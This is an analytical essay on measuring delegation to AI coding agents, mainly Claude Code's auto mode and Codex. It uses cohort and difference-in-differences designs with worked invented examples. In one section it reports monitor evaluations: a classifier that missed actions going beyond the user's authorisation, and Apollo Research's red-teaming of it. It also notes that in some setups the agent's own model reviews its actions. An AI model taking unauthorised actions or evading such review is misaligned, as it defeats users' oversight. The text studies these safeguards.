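The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Both explanations seem plausible. Changes in users and tasks could also have contributed to the earlier rise, part of which took place over the same holidays.

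*Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, from the newsletter Latent Space, describes the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. A rebound would be closer to the jump that Anthropic did not find. But Anthropic published its study within two weeks of that release, and such a short rebound in a seven-day average is weak evidence.

A longer series from outside the company shows no clear trend. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent sessions from open-source developers between January and September 2026. Median turn length stayed fairly stable, and the longest turns fluctuated, with a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes over the whole period. The shares of turns in which users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work were also roughly steady. During these months, developers got several new models, and auto mode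 was introduced and became the default on most individual plans. Open-source developers may differ from the typical customer, and the dataset's oversight measures don't show how often people approved individual actions. Even so, the data suggest that the rise of late 2025 was not the start of a general, steady increase.

The kind of work also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, grew from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average session, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar jobs, rose by 27%. Turns could therefore get longer because users brought different kinds of jobs, even if their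 willingness to leave any given job unchecked stayed the same. The growth in operating software also suggests that more tasks were consequential, since a bad deployment is often harder to undo than a bad edit, though the study didn't measure this.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's autonomy study also compares people by how much they had used Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, so the agent needed no manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

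Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the pattern is some evidence that experienced users are still paying attention rather than simply neglecting to supervise.

Users interrupt agents for different reasons, however. When Anthropic had Claude classify the interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help to carry on alone. These figures don't show how many harmful actions people caught. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

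The climb from 20% to 40% may not reflect growing trust alone, because the people at the two ends of the curve differ in other ways. The analysis covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more inclined to auto-approve from the beginning. Users who found the agent unreliable would often have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

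Users' later sessions also tended to run on newer models. A person who used Claude Code ten times a day from 19 September would have reached 750 sessions in early December, shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The curve therefore combines the effects of experience and better models. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have wanted to give Claude more independence from the start but taken a while to change the setting.

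Human involvement also varies with the complexity of the task. On Anthropic's public API, which companies use to build their own agents, a person was involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. If better models lead people to attempt more complex work, supervision of individual actions can fall even if no one has decided to trust the agent more.

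### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

The study's figures for Anthropic staff are more useful for identifying causes because they include a measure of performance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A better model would easily explain a fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. Greater trust would also explain it. If an agent makes six mistakes in a session and the user steps in for 90% of them, there are 5.4 interventions. The number falls to 3.3 if the agent makes about 3.7 mistakes and the user still steps in for 90% of them, or if the agent still makes six mistakes and a more trusting user steps in for only 55%.

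The success rate makes the second version less likely as a complete explanation. If staff had stopped correcting an unchanged agent, its success rate would probably have fallen. But the agent could have made somewhat fewer mistakes while staff let more of them pass. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions, which would raise the success rate and reduce interventions even with the same model.

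The two numbers also cover different work, since the success rate is for the hardest category of task only and the intervention figure is an average per session. Claude judged both how difficult each task was and whether the task succeeded. A fairer test would compare interventions on tasks of equal difficulty and count the mistakes that nobody corrected.

### Bigger tasks in Codex

OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the jobs people give Codex. It estimates how long each request would take an experienced person without AI, rather than how long the agent spends on it. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

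A small model, gpt-5-mini, made the estimates by reading the conversations. The researchers told it to count only hands-on work and to ignore waiting, approvals and the time the AI took. They applied it to a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. To check the method, they had the model estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings.

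This is reasonable evidence that the model can distinguish easy requests from hard ones. It is weaker evidence about the eight-hour threshold, because Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, quite different from a day's work on a large software project. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the research, calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". An error in the threshold would affect the trend less than the level, provided that the model made the same error in December as in May.

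The share can also rise because people use Codex more often, even if their typical request stays the same, since the measure counts anyone who sends at least one large request in a month. If each request has a 1% chance of being that large, someone who sends 10 a month has about a 10% chance of being counted, and someone who sends 30 has about a 26% chance. Heavier use is unlikely to account for all of the rise from 2.1% to 25.6%, because that would take about 14 times as many requests per person if nothing else changed.

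The mix of users also changed. The number of weekly active Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and growth was fastest among people who weren't developers. OpenAI also opened Codex to its free plan and launched desktop apps. It is unclear which way these changes bias the data. Newcomers might start with small experiments, or they might ask for an entire app in their first message because they don't know how to divide up the work.

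Johnston and colleagues say that task complexity changed as the models improved and as people gained experience in assigning work to Codex. They do not try to separate the two. OpenAI's summary credits "stronger models and new product features", which counts capability and safeguards together. GPT-5.5 and Auto-review were released together near the end of the period. The chart has one figure per month, with only partial data for February and March, so it can't show whether requests grew faster after that release.

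The size of a request also doesn't measure how closely the user supervised the work, because a user can ask for eight hours of work and approve every command along the way. The figures also include requests that Codex failed to complete. Size doesn't measure the stakes either, since a hobby game might take a person several days to build, while a command that wipes a company's customer records takes a few seconds to type.

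Johnston and colleagues have better evidence that capability alone isn't sufficient. If it were, they argue, people would use agents similarly wherever the same model was available. They found that Codex accounted for 16.5% of the text that OpenAI's models generated across Codex and ChatGPT for individual users, 63.3% for organisations outside OpenAI and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. This comparison avoids the problems with the smoothness argument because it looks at different groups at the same time.

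The groups differ in too many ways, however, for the comparison to identify what else matters. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and get a lot of help from colleagues. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share rose from about 20% to 75% within a month, starting in early April. GPT-5.5 and Auto-review came out during that month, but OpenAI had also been running a campaign to get staff to adopt Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback, so the jump may not be the effect of a release.

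### A reversal in Claude.ai

Delegation doesn't always increase as models improve. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) tracked "directive" conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, in which a user hands over a whole task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Their share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, well below what the earlier rise would have predicted.

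In a directive conversation in a chat window, Claude may only be writing text, which is not quite delegation to an agent. The reversal still shows how much a product can affect such a measure. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, including file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work back and forth with Claude. They think the underlying trend is still towards handing over whole tasks, because the November share was higher than the previous January's, but that the August figure made the trend look faster than it was. Each figure comes from one week's sample, so chance or the season may explain some of the August peak.

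People may also have moved their directive work to other products. Anthropic (2026), in its March Economic Index report, describes coding tasks moving from Claude.ai to more automated products such as Claude Code. If 39 of every 100 Claude.ai conversations are directive and 10 of those move to Claude Code, the directive share on Claude.ai falls from 39% to 32% (29 of 90), even though nobody has become less willing to delegate. The actual decline was spread across many kinds of work, so this movement between products probably explains only part of it.

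The same report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks in chat, and more likely to refine the work together with Claude. The auto-approval curve in Claude Code would lead one to expect the opposite. Experience doesn't seem to make people delegate more in general, but with it they may learn which product to use for which job.

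### Permissions that users loosen by hand

Changes in permission mode don't capture a good deal of delegation, because users can also write rules that let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules covering programs such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

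People who loosen permissions in these ways aren't relying on an automatic reviewer. Bypass mode has no reviewer, and auto mode sets aside the broadest rules because they would let commands skip its classifier. A large amount of unsupervised work would therefore exist even without auto mode, which is evidence against attributing all of the growth in delegation to the new safeguard.

The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, but this may overstate how quickly habits were changing. A rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it, so a person who wrote one in January and then forgot about it still counts in June. The bypass figure better reflects current habits because it describes current sessions. But Anthropic gives it for only one date, so it doesn't show whether bypass became more common after each new model or less common after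 auto mode arrived.

Some of the loosening may have little to do with confidence in either the model or the safeguards. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff put in six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. In the earlier calculation, this means that review takes more time. People with that much to read will check less of it even if they trust the agent no more than before, and Anthropic's staff have responded by building tools to monitor their agents' work.

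People also seem to check larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users approve nearly all requests to run individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

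## Comparing users who stay on the same model version

If users keep the same model version from before a safeguard is introduced until well after, a better model can't explain a change in how much they delegate. A group of such users followed over time is a version-pinned cohort. In the table of four outcomes, they move along a single row, from one model without the safeguard to the same model with it.

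No AI company appears to have published a comparison of this kind for an agent safeguard. Claude Code logs the model's name with every request, so the basic records exist. The difficulties are deciding what counts as the same model and accounting for which users end up in the group.

### How people end up on one version

A Claude Code user can choose a model by its full name or by an alias. The alias "opus" selects whichever version of Opus, Anthropic's larger class of model, the company currently recommends. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a page of the product's documentation, shows that this alias changed three times in 2026, to Opus 4.8, then Opus 5, then Opus 5.5. Choosing a full name, such as claude-opus-4-6, keeps the user on one version and is called pinning. Some older full names also contain a date, as in claude-opus-4-5-20251101.

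When a user selects a model by alias, the model can change without the user doing anything. *How to Add Old Models to Claude Code /model Picker* (recca0120, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes this happening on the day Opus 4.7 came out. The alias switched to the new version without a notification, and Opus 4.6 disappeared from the menu. An analyst therefore has to use the model name on each request, not the user's earlier selection.

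A user's pinned model version can also change without the user choosing a new one. Some users had selected Anthropic's Fable 5 from the menu, but a later Claude Code update changed that saved choice to the alias "fable", which then pointed to Fable 5.1. Some newer models also pass requests to an older model when their safety filters flag the content. If Opus 5.5 flags a cybersecurity request, for example, Opus 4.8 answers it and normally handles the rest of the session. Anthropic expects this to happen often in security testing, so an analyst who discards every session with a model change would lose a lot of security work, where mistakes can be expensive.

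Administrators can pin a whole organisation to one model version, but this takes several settings. The setting that names a model only determines which model a session starts with, and staff can still switch. A list of permitted models restricts switching. However, unless the administrator asks for exact matches, an entry for Opus 5 also allows Opus 5.5 as soon as Claude Code supports it, so a company may have moved off Opus 5 some time ago without realising it.

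### Following the cohort

An analyst could run the comparison like this:

1. Take a period before the safeguard's release, such as four weeks, and assign each user to a cohort by the model they used in it.
2. Measure delegation in that period, for instance as the share of sessions in which the agent worked without asking a person for approval.
3. Measure the same share for the same people over an equal period after the release, whether or not they turned the safeguard on.
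4. Keep anyone who later changes model in their original cohort, and count how many people did.

The third step matters because people choose whether to use a safeguard like auto mode. Those who turn it on were probably already more willing to delegate, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the safeguard's effect with the effect of their earlier habits. Following the whole cohort measures the effect of making the safeguard available. That effect will be smaller than the effect on people who use the safeguard, but it is often what a company needs to know when deciding whether to release it.

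The last step follows a rule from medical trials, where researchers count patients in the group they started in even if they stop taking the drug. Dropping people who change model can be worse than keeping them, even though the cohort is meant to hold the model fixed. In an invented cohort of 1,000 people with equal numbers of sessions, 600 are cautious and leave the agent alone in 20% of sessions, while 400 are keen and do so in 45%, so the average is 30%. A safeguard then raises the keen users' share to 55% and has no effect on the cautious ones. If everyone kept the old model, the average would rise to 34%, so the safeguard's true effect on the cohort is 4 percentage points.

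Now suppose that all the keen users also move to a new model soon afterwards, and that this raises their share by another 5 points, to 60%. An analyst who drops them sees only the cautious users, whose share is still 20%, and concludes that the safeguard did nothing. If the analyst drops them only from the later figures, delegation seems to fall from 30% to 20%. Keeping all 1,000 people gives a rise from 30% to 36%. This is 2 points too high, but the analyst can say where the error comes from:

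error = share of the cohort that switched × average effect of the new model on those who switched

Here the error is 40% × 5 points, or 2 points. The analyst knows what share of the cohort switched but not how much the new model raised their delegation. If only 5% had switched, the error would be 1 point even if the new model had raised their delegation by 20 points. The design therefore works best over a short period in which few people change model. When many switch, the estimate starts to mix the effects of the safeguards and the new model again.

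### Why sorting sessions by model goes wrong

People choose models to suit their tasks, so the tasks done on the old model may differ before and after the safeguard. This makes it risky to skip the cohorts and compare all sessions on that model, though doing so would be easier. In a sample from February 2026, Anthropic found that paying users of Claude.ai ran 55% of their computing and mathematical tasks on Opus, compared with 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage usually paid for a task, the share of conversations on Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points on the company's API. The API figure is probably the better guide here, because Claude Code made up a large part of that traffic.

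These slopes are fairly modest. A task from a $60-an-hour job would be about 8 percentage points more likely to run on Opus through the API than one from a $30-an-hour job. But the wage is an average for an occupation, so it is the same whether a developer is correcting a typo or changing a live database. People may well choose models more carefully within their own work than the wage figures suggest.

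Another invented example shows the damage this can do. Users leave the agent alone in 20% of their valuable tasks and 50% of their routine ones, whichever model they use. Half of their tasks are valuable, so the overall share is 35%. A new model and a new safeguard then arrive, and neither changes anyone's willingness to delegate. Users move half of their sessions to the new model, mostly the valuable ones:

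| Sessions | Valuable tasks | Agent left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release, all on the old model | 50% | 35% |
| After the release, on the old model | 30% | 41% |
| After the release, on the new model | 70% | 29% |

Each person's share across all their sessions is still 35%, but the share in sessions on the old model rises by 6 points. Because the model is held fixed in those sessions, the rise could be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard. The new model could also wrongly appear to make people more careful. Following each person across all their sessions would avoid both mistakes.

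### The nearest published comparison

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report comes closest to a same-model comparison, though it compared products, not safeguards. It used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat product and in Cowork, the part of Anthropic's desktop app for agentic work.

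About a third of that gap came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest from people handing over more of the decisions on the same kinds of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single prompt.

Claude Code sessions also ran on stronger models, with 54% using Opus compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. To check whether this explained the gap, Anthropic compared only conversations on Sonnet, its mid-sized model class, and Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The company concluded that the product likely matters more than the model.

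The comparison is good evidence that people hand over more decisions in one product than another even when the class of model is the same. Better models are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for differences in delegation. The conclusion about which matters more is weaker. Suppose that the product adds 0.26 points whatever the model, and that moving from Sonnet to Opus adds a fixed amount, m, in either product. The difference in Opus use then has to account for the rest of the gap:

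0.37 = 0.26 + m × (0.54 − 0.10)

This gives m = 0.25, so changing the model would matter about as much as changing the product. The product seems more important in the published figures partly because the two groups use entirely different products but differ by only 44 percentage points in their use of Opus. The calculation is rough because it ignores Haiku, Anthropic's smallest class of model, and because part of m must reflect people's habit of saving Opus for certain tasks. But it shows that the Sonnet comparison doesn't settle whether the product matters more than the model.

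The comparison between Claude Code and chat also can't isolate the effect of a safeguard, because the two differ in their tools, interface and users as well as their permission modes. The 0.26-point difference includes the effects of all of these. "Sonnet" is a family of models, so the two groups may also have used different mixes of versions. The score measures how much Claude decides, not whether a person approves its actions.

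An equivalent test of a safeguard would compare how the same people used Claude Code, on one version of Sonnet, before and after they got access to auto mode.

### What changes behind a fixed name

Pinning an agent to a dated model version keeps the model the same, but the product around the model still changes. The date matters because a general name such as "GPT-4" can refer to different versions over time. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Someone who asked only for "GPT-4" during those months could have moved from one version to the other without knowing.

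The complaints about Claude in the spring of 2026 are a clear case. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had told users about a cut in the default effort level, made because Claude had been using too many tokens (the units of text that count towards usage limits). A fuller account later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the product. None of them involved a new model, and some of them overlapped with the launch of auto mode for Team customers:

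| Date in 2026 | What changed in Claude Code | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort fell from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 24 March | Auto mode launched on the Team plan | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March | A bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 7 April | Default effort went back to high | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixed the bug | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
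| 16 April | A new instruction told the model to keep its answers short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| 20 April | Anthropic removed the instruction | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The instruction about short answers was part of the system prompt, the standing text that a product sends to the model along with the user's request. When Anthropic tested removing it, one evaluation showed that the instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%.

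For a Team customer who stayed on Opus 4.6 throughout, a bug could make the model start losing track of its task two days after auto mode arrived. If this customer's delegation stayed flat over the following weeks, auto mode may have had no effect, or it may have raised delegation while the bug lowered it. If delegation then rose in mid-April, the rise could be a delayed response to auto mode or just a response to Claude working properly again.

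The effort level appears on every request, and Anthropic says most users kept the medium default, so an analyst could see the change in effort level and split the data by it. The bug and the new instruction are harder to detect because the model's name and the effort setting stayed the same. Anthropic itself had trouble telling the early complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. An outside analyst with a few months of exported data would have had little chance of detecting them. Recording each session's Claude Code version would be a sensible precaution, since the fixes arrived in particular versions.

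### The safeguard changes as well

Much of auto mode has changed under the same name, including the model behind its classifier, which moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. When the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found that it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Later, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

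The 17% and the 7% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure the total improvement. If the fall from 12% to 7% held in ordinary use and users knew about it, the largest stake worth leaving unreviewed in the earlier calculation would rise by about 70%, with no change in the agent's model or the permission mode. Assuming the fall would hold in ordinary use is generous, since Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

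A user who updates Claude Code can get stricter safeguards while staying on the same model. Anthropic lists several kinds of action that auto mode blocks only from a certain version of the program onwards, such as asking a cloud service for the machine's own credentials.

Pinning a model version can also change the safeguard. If an organisation's list of permitted models leaves out Sonnet 5, classifier requests that would have gone to it usually go to the session's own model instead. In a company that allows only Opus 4.7, for example, Opus 4.7 may review its own actions. The organisations with the tightest control over the agent's model may therefore have a different reviewer from everyone else, so their response to auto mode may not be typical of other users.

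A recently added setting lets users pin the reviewer too, by naming the classifier's model. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's servers now do the reviewing, and the user has to turn that off first. A careful study would fix the agent's model, the effort level, the classifier's model and the version of Claude Code. Few people would fix all four outside a planned experiment.

### The combination that never occurs

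The cohort design requires users who start using the safeguard, auto mode, while staying on the same model version. Users of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models can't do this because auto mode doesn't run on those models. If they select auto mode in their settings, the session starts in manual mode instead. Following more users therefore won't produce any data on these models with the safeguard.

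The rule has also varied between plans. According to the Claude Code Changelog, auto mode came to Max subscribers in April "when using Opus 4.7". Max subscribers who preferred Opus 4.6 didn't get it then, although Team customers had been able to use it with Opus 4.6 since March. An analyst could only guess from the Team customers' response what Max subscribers would have done with auto mode on Opus 4.6, because Team customers work in organisations, often with an administrator who decides what they may use.

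Because of this rule, a safeguard can lead users to upgrade to a more capable model. A programmer who was content with Opus 4.5 but tired of approving commands has to switch models to get auto mode. If the programmer then delegates more, the whole increase is in one sense a result of releasing the safeguard, since without it they would have kept the old model. But part of the increase may come from the new model's better work. Keeping the programmer in the Opus 4.5 cohort after the switch captures the combined effect of the safeguard and the new model, but can't separate the two.

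The empty cell is a problem for anyone who wants to know how much of a past rise in delegation came from the model and how much from the safeguard, or to estimate the interaction between the two. The manager in the earlier example can ignore it, because they will keep the new model either way.

Users on unsupported models can still serve as a comparison group. Holidays, deadlines and news about AI accidents affect them too, so a change in their delegation suggests what would have happened to other users without auto mode. They would have been a poor guide in the spring of 2026, however, because people on Opus 4.5 seem to have avoided the quality problems. Anthropic lists only Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as affected.

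### Who pins, and how long a cohort lasts

Most people have no reason to stay on an old model, so those who do are likely to be unusual. Some stay to save money. The developer who blogged about the missing Opus 4.6 had calculated from three months of bills that Opus 4.7 used up the subscription's allowance 2.4 times as fast. Others may have found a new version disappointing, or may not want to repeat the tests they ran on the old one. People who study their bills and read release notes may also pay more attention to what their agent does, and they might respond less, or more sensibly, to a safeguard than the average user.

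Anthropic advises companies that use Claude Code through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock to pin model versions before they give it to staff, so that administrators decide when everyone moves to a new model. But auto mode on Bedrock requires a model newer than Opus 4.6, so a company that pinned Opus 4.6 early and stayed on it there doesn't have auto mode. As a result, some of the customers most likely to form a stable cohort on an older model can't be used to test this safeguard.

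Analysts can avoid much of this selection by studying people who stay on one model without deciding to. Everyone who uses an alias such as "sonnet" keeps the same model version until the alias moves to another. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records that auto mode became available on the Pro plan and with Sonnet 4.6 that week. The "sonnet" alias moved to Sonnet 5 some fifty versions of Claude Code later, apparently around the end of June. For about six weeks, ordinary Pro users on that alias could therefore have had a new safeguard, auto mode, with an unchanged model.

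Anthropic could follow these users in its own records, and the result would apply to a much broader group than people who pin a model version. The comparison would still have weaknesses. A new command for reviewing code came out in the same week as auto mode on Pro. Opus 4.8 seems to have followed within days and may have drawn some users away. Six weeks may also be too short for habits to settle.

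Model retirement limits how long a study can follow users on the same version, because requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. The company gave notice for Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, about 14 months after the date in its name. It plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies, but says elsewhere that it can't keep every model available because the cost grows roughly in line with the number it serves.

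Other platforms may withdraw a model sooner, which ends the cohort there. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September. For Opus 4.6, that was at least five months before Anthropic's retirement date. Copilot would also drop Sonnet 4.6 that day, except for individual subscribers on annual plans, so any later study of Sonnet 4.6 in Copilot would cover only those subscribers.

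A cohort can also become unrepresentative before the model is retired. Once a company announces a retirement date, organised users may leave early to test a replacement, and the people who remain in the last few weeks are those who ignore notices or have no time to migrate. It would be safer to end the comparison on the day of the announcement.

Once Opus 4.5 is removed from Anthropic's API, Haiku 4.5 will be the last of the three 4.5 models available there. Analysts studying how people delegate on a model that can't run auto mode will then have to rely on data from Haiku 4.5 users and whatever older records the company has kept.

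## Using releases that reach different users at different times

When an analyst follows people who stay on one model, anything else that changes during the same weeks can look like an effect of the safeguard, as the bug that made Claude forgetful in March 2026 could. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, but a staggered release, which reaches different groups of users on different dates, can help. The analyst takes the change in delegation among people who got the safeguard and subtracts the change over the same weeks among people who did not. Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the bug's effect as long as the bug changed delegation by the same amount in both groups. Evans's correction for newer cars used the same principle.

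Anthropic released auto mode like this, one subscription plan at a time.

### The auto mode calendar

Anthropic started with the Team plan and promised auto mode to Enterprise and API customers within days. Max and Pro subscribers got it later, and from 14 August new sessions on all three plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Several new models came out during the same months:

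| Date in 2026 | What happened | Team | Max | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode on Team | Safeguard | No change | No change |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7, and auto mode on Max | Model | Both | Model, if they had it |
| Week of 18 May | Auto mode on Pro | No change | No change | Safeguard |
| Late May (approximate) | Opus 4.8 | Model | Model | Model, if they had it |
| End of June (approximate) | Sonnet 5 | Model | Model | Model |
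| 10 July | General availability | No change | No change | No change |
| By 7 August | Opus 5 | Model | Model | Model, if they had it |
| 7 August | End of charges for the reviewer | Safeguard (price) | Safeguard (price) | Safeguard (price) |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default | Safeguard (default) | Safeguard (default) | Safeguard (default) |

The July date isn't very useful because all three plans already had auto mode by then. Sonnet 5 may count as both a model change and a safeguard change, since auto mode's classifier also moved to Sonnet 5 at some point.

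It is less certain that Pro users got Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic's May release notes describe auto mode on Pro as supporting Sonnet 4.6 "alongside Opus", so Pro users could probably run some version of Opus by then. The model name on each request would show whether they were using Opus 4.7 in April. This matters because Pro is the natural comparison group for Max that month, and a Pro user who stayed on Sonnet 4.6 received neither the new model nor the safeguard.

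The same release notes describe Sonnet 4.6 support as new, although auto mode already worked with Sonnet 4.6 on the Team plan at launch. If support lapsed in between, some Team users lost the safeguard for a while without changing plan or model.

"Having the safeguard" also meant different things in March and August. In March, developers had to enable auto mode with a command, and it was off by default in the desktop app. By August, it was free and users had to opt out. An analyst who treats these as the same change will get an average that doesn't describe the effect of either one.

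### Estimating the separate effects

With data from several plans and dates, an analyst could fit this regression:

Y = user effect + date effect + βS + γM + δSM + error

Y is the amount a user delegates in a given week. The user effect is that user's usual level of delegation, and the date effect is the change shared by all users that week. S is 1 if the user has access to the safeguard and 0 otherwise, and M is defined the same way for the new model. β is the safeguard's effect under the old model, and γ is the new model's effect without the safeguard. δ is the interaction, so the safeguard's effect under the new model is β + δ.

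Separating the three takes particular kinds of staggering:

- For β, some users must gain the safeguard while still on the old model, and others must stay on the old model without it.
- For γ, some users without the safeguard must gain the new model at a time when others don't.
- For δ, the analyst must see the safeguard's effect under both models, or compare how people with and without the safeguard respond to the new model.

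Here is an invented example, in which Y is the percentage of sessions where the agent works alone and all Pro users do get Opus 4.7 in April. The figures are changes in percentage points:

| Plan | Change in March | Change in April |
|---|---|---|
| Team | +7 (gains the safeguard) | +7 (gains the model, already has the safeguard) |
| Max | +1 (no change) | +13 (gains both) |
| Pro | +1 (no change) | +6 (gains the model) |

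In March, Team rises by 6 points more than the others, so the safeguard adds 6 points under the old model (β = 6). In April, Max and Pro both get the new model, but only Max gets the safeguard. The 7-point gap between them is the safeguard's effect under the new model, so the interaction is 7 − 6 = 1 point. Comparing Team with Pro in April gives the same answer, because both get the new model but Team, which already has the safeguard, rises by 1 point more.

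The model's own effect is still unknown. All three plans got Opus 4.7 on the same day, so the regression can't distinguish γ from the date effect, and Pro's 6-point rise could include both. If there would have been a 1-point rise in April anyway, as there was in March, the model added 5 points. If a burst of good publicity for coding agents added 4 points, the model added only 2. To estimate γ, the analyst needs people who didn't get Opus 4.7 that day, such as staff at companies that had pinned an older version.

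The staggering therefore gives better information about the safeguard than about the model.

### What the example takes for granted

The calculation assumes that all three plans would have changed by the same amount without the releases, and that each release affects them equally. The 1-point interaction comes from comparing auto mode's effect on Team in March with its effect on Max in April, but an administrator can turn the feature off on Team, while Max subscribers decide for themselves.

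Suppose auto mode raises delegation by 20 points among people who switch it on, whichever model they use. If 30% of Team users and 35% of Max users switch it on, making it available adds 6 points on Team and 7 on Max. The 1-point difference looks like an interaction with the model, but it comes entirely from the difference in uptake.

The April comparison between Team and Pro works only if Team's response to auto mode had levelled off by 16 April. If growing uptake would have added another 2 points on Team that month anyway, Team rises by 9 points and the comparison gives an interaction of 3. The comparison that uses Max still gives 1, so the analyst could tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. But if Max users also responded to auto mode by 2 points more than Team users had, Max would rise by 15 points and both comparisons would wrongly give 3.

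The comparison also assumes that people don't change plans to get the feature. A keen Pro user who upgraded to Max in April for auto mode would raise Max's average and lower Pro's. Keeping everyone in their original group fixes this, as it does for people who change models.

An interaction of 1 point would be hard to detect even if all of this held. If the change on each plan has a standard error of 1 point, the 95% range for the safeguard's March effect is about 3.6 to 8.4 points, so there is clearly some effect. The range for the interaction, from comparing Team with Pro, is about −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the interaction could easily be zero. More users would reduce the error from differences between individuals, but not the error from events that affect a whole plan, such as a change in its usage limits, because there are only three plans to compare.

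### How one effect can leak into another

It would be natural to put all the dates into one regression and let the software sort out the effects. The economists de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, show why this can go wrong. They study regressions with group effects, date effects and two or more treatments, which here are the safeguard and the new model. They prove that the coefficient on one treatment is, on average, the sum of two parts:

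- a weighted sum of that treatment's own effects in each group and period, with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative
- a weighted sum of the other treatment's effects, with weights that add up to 0

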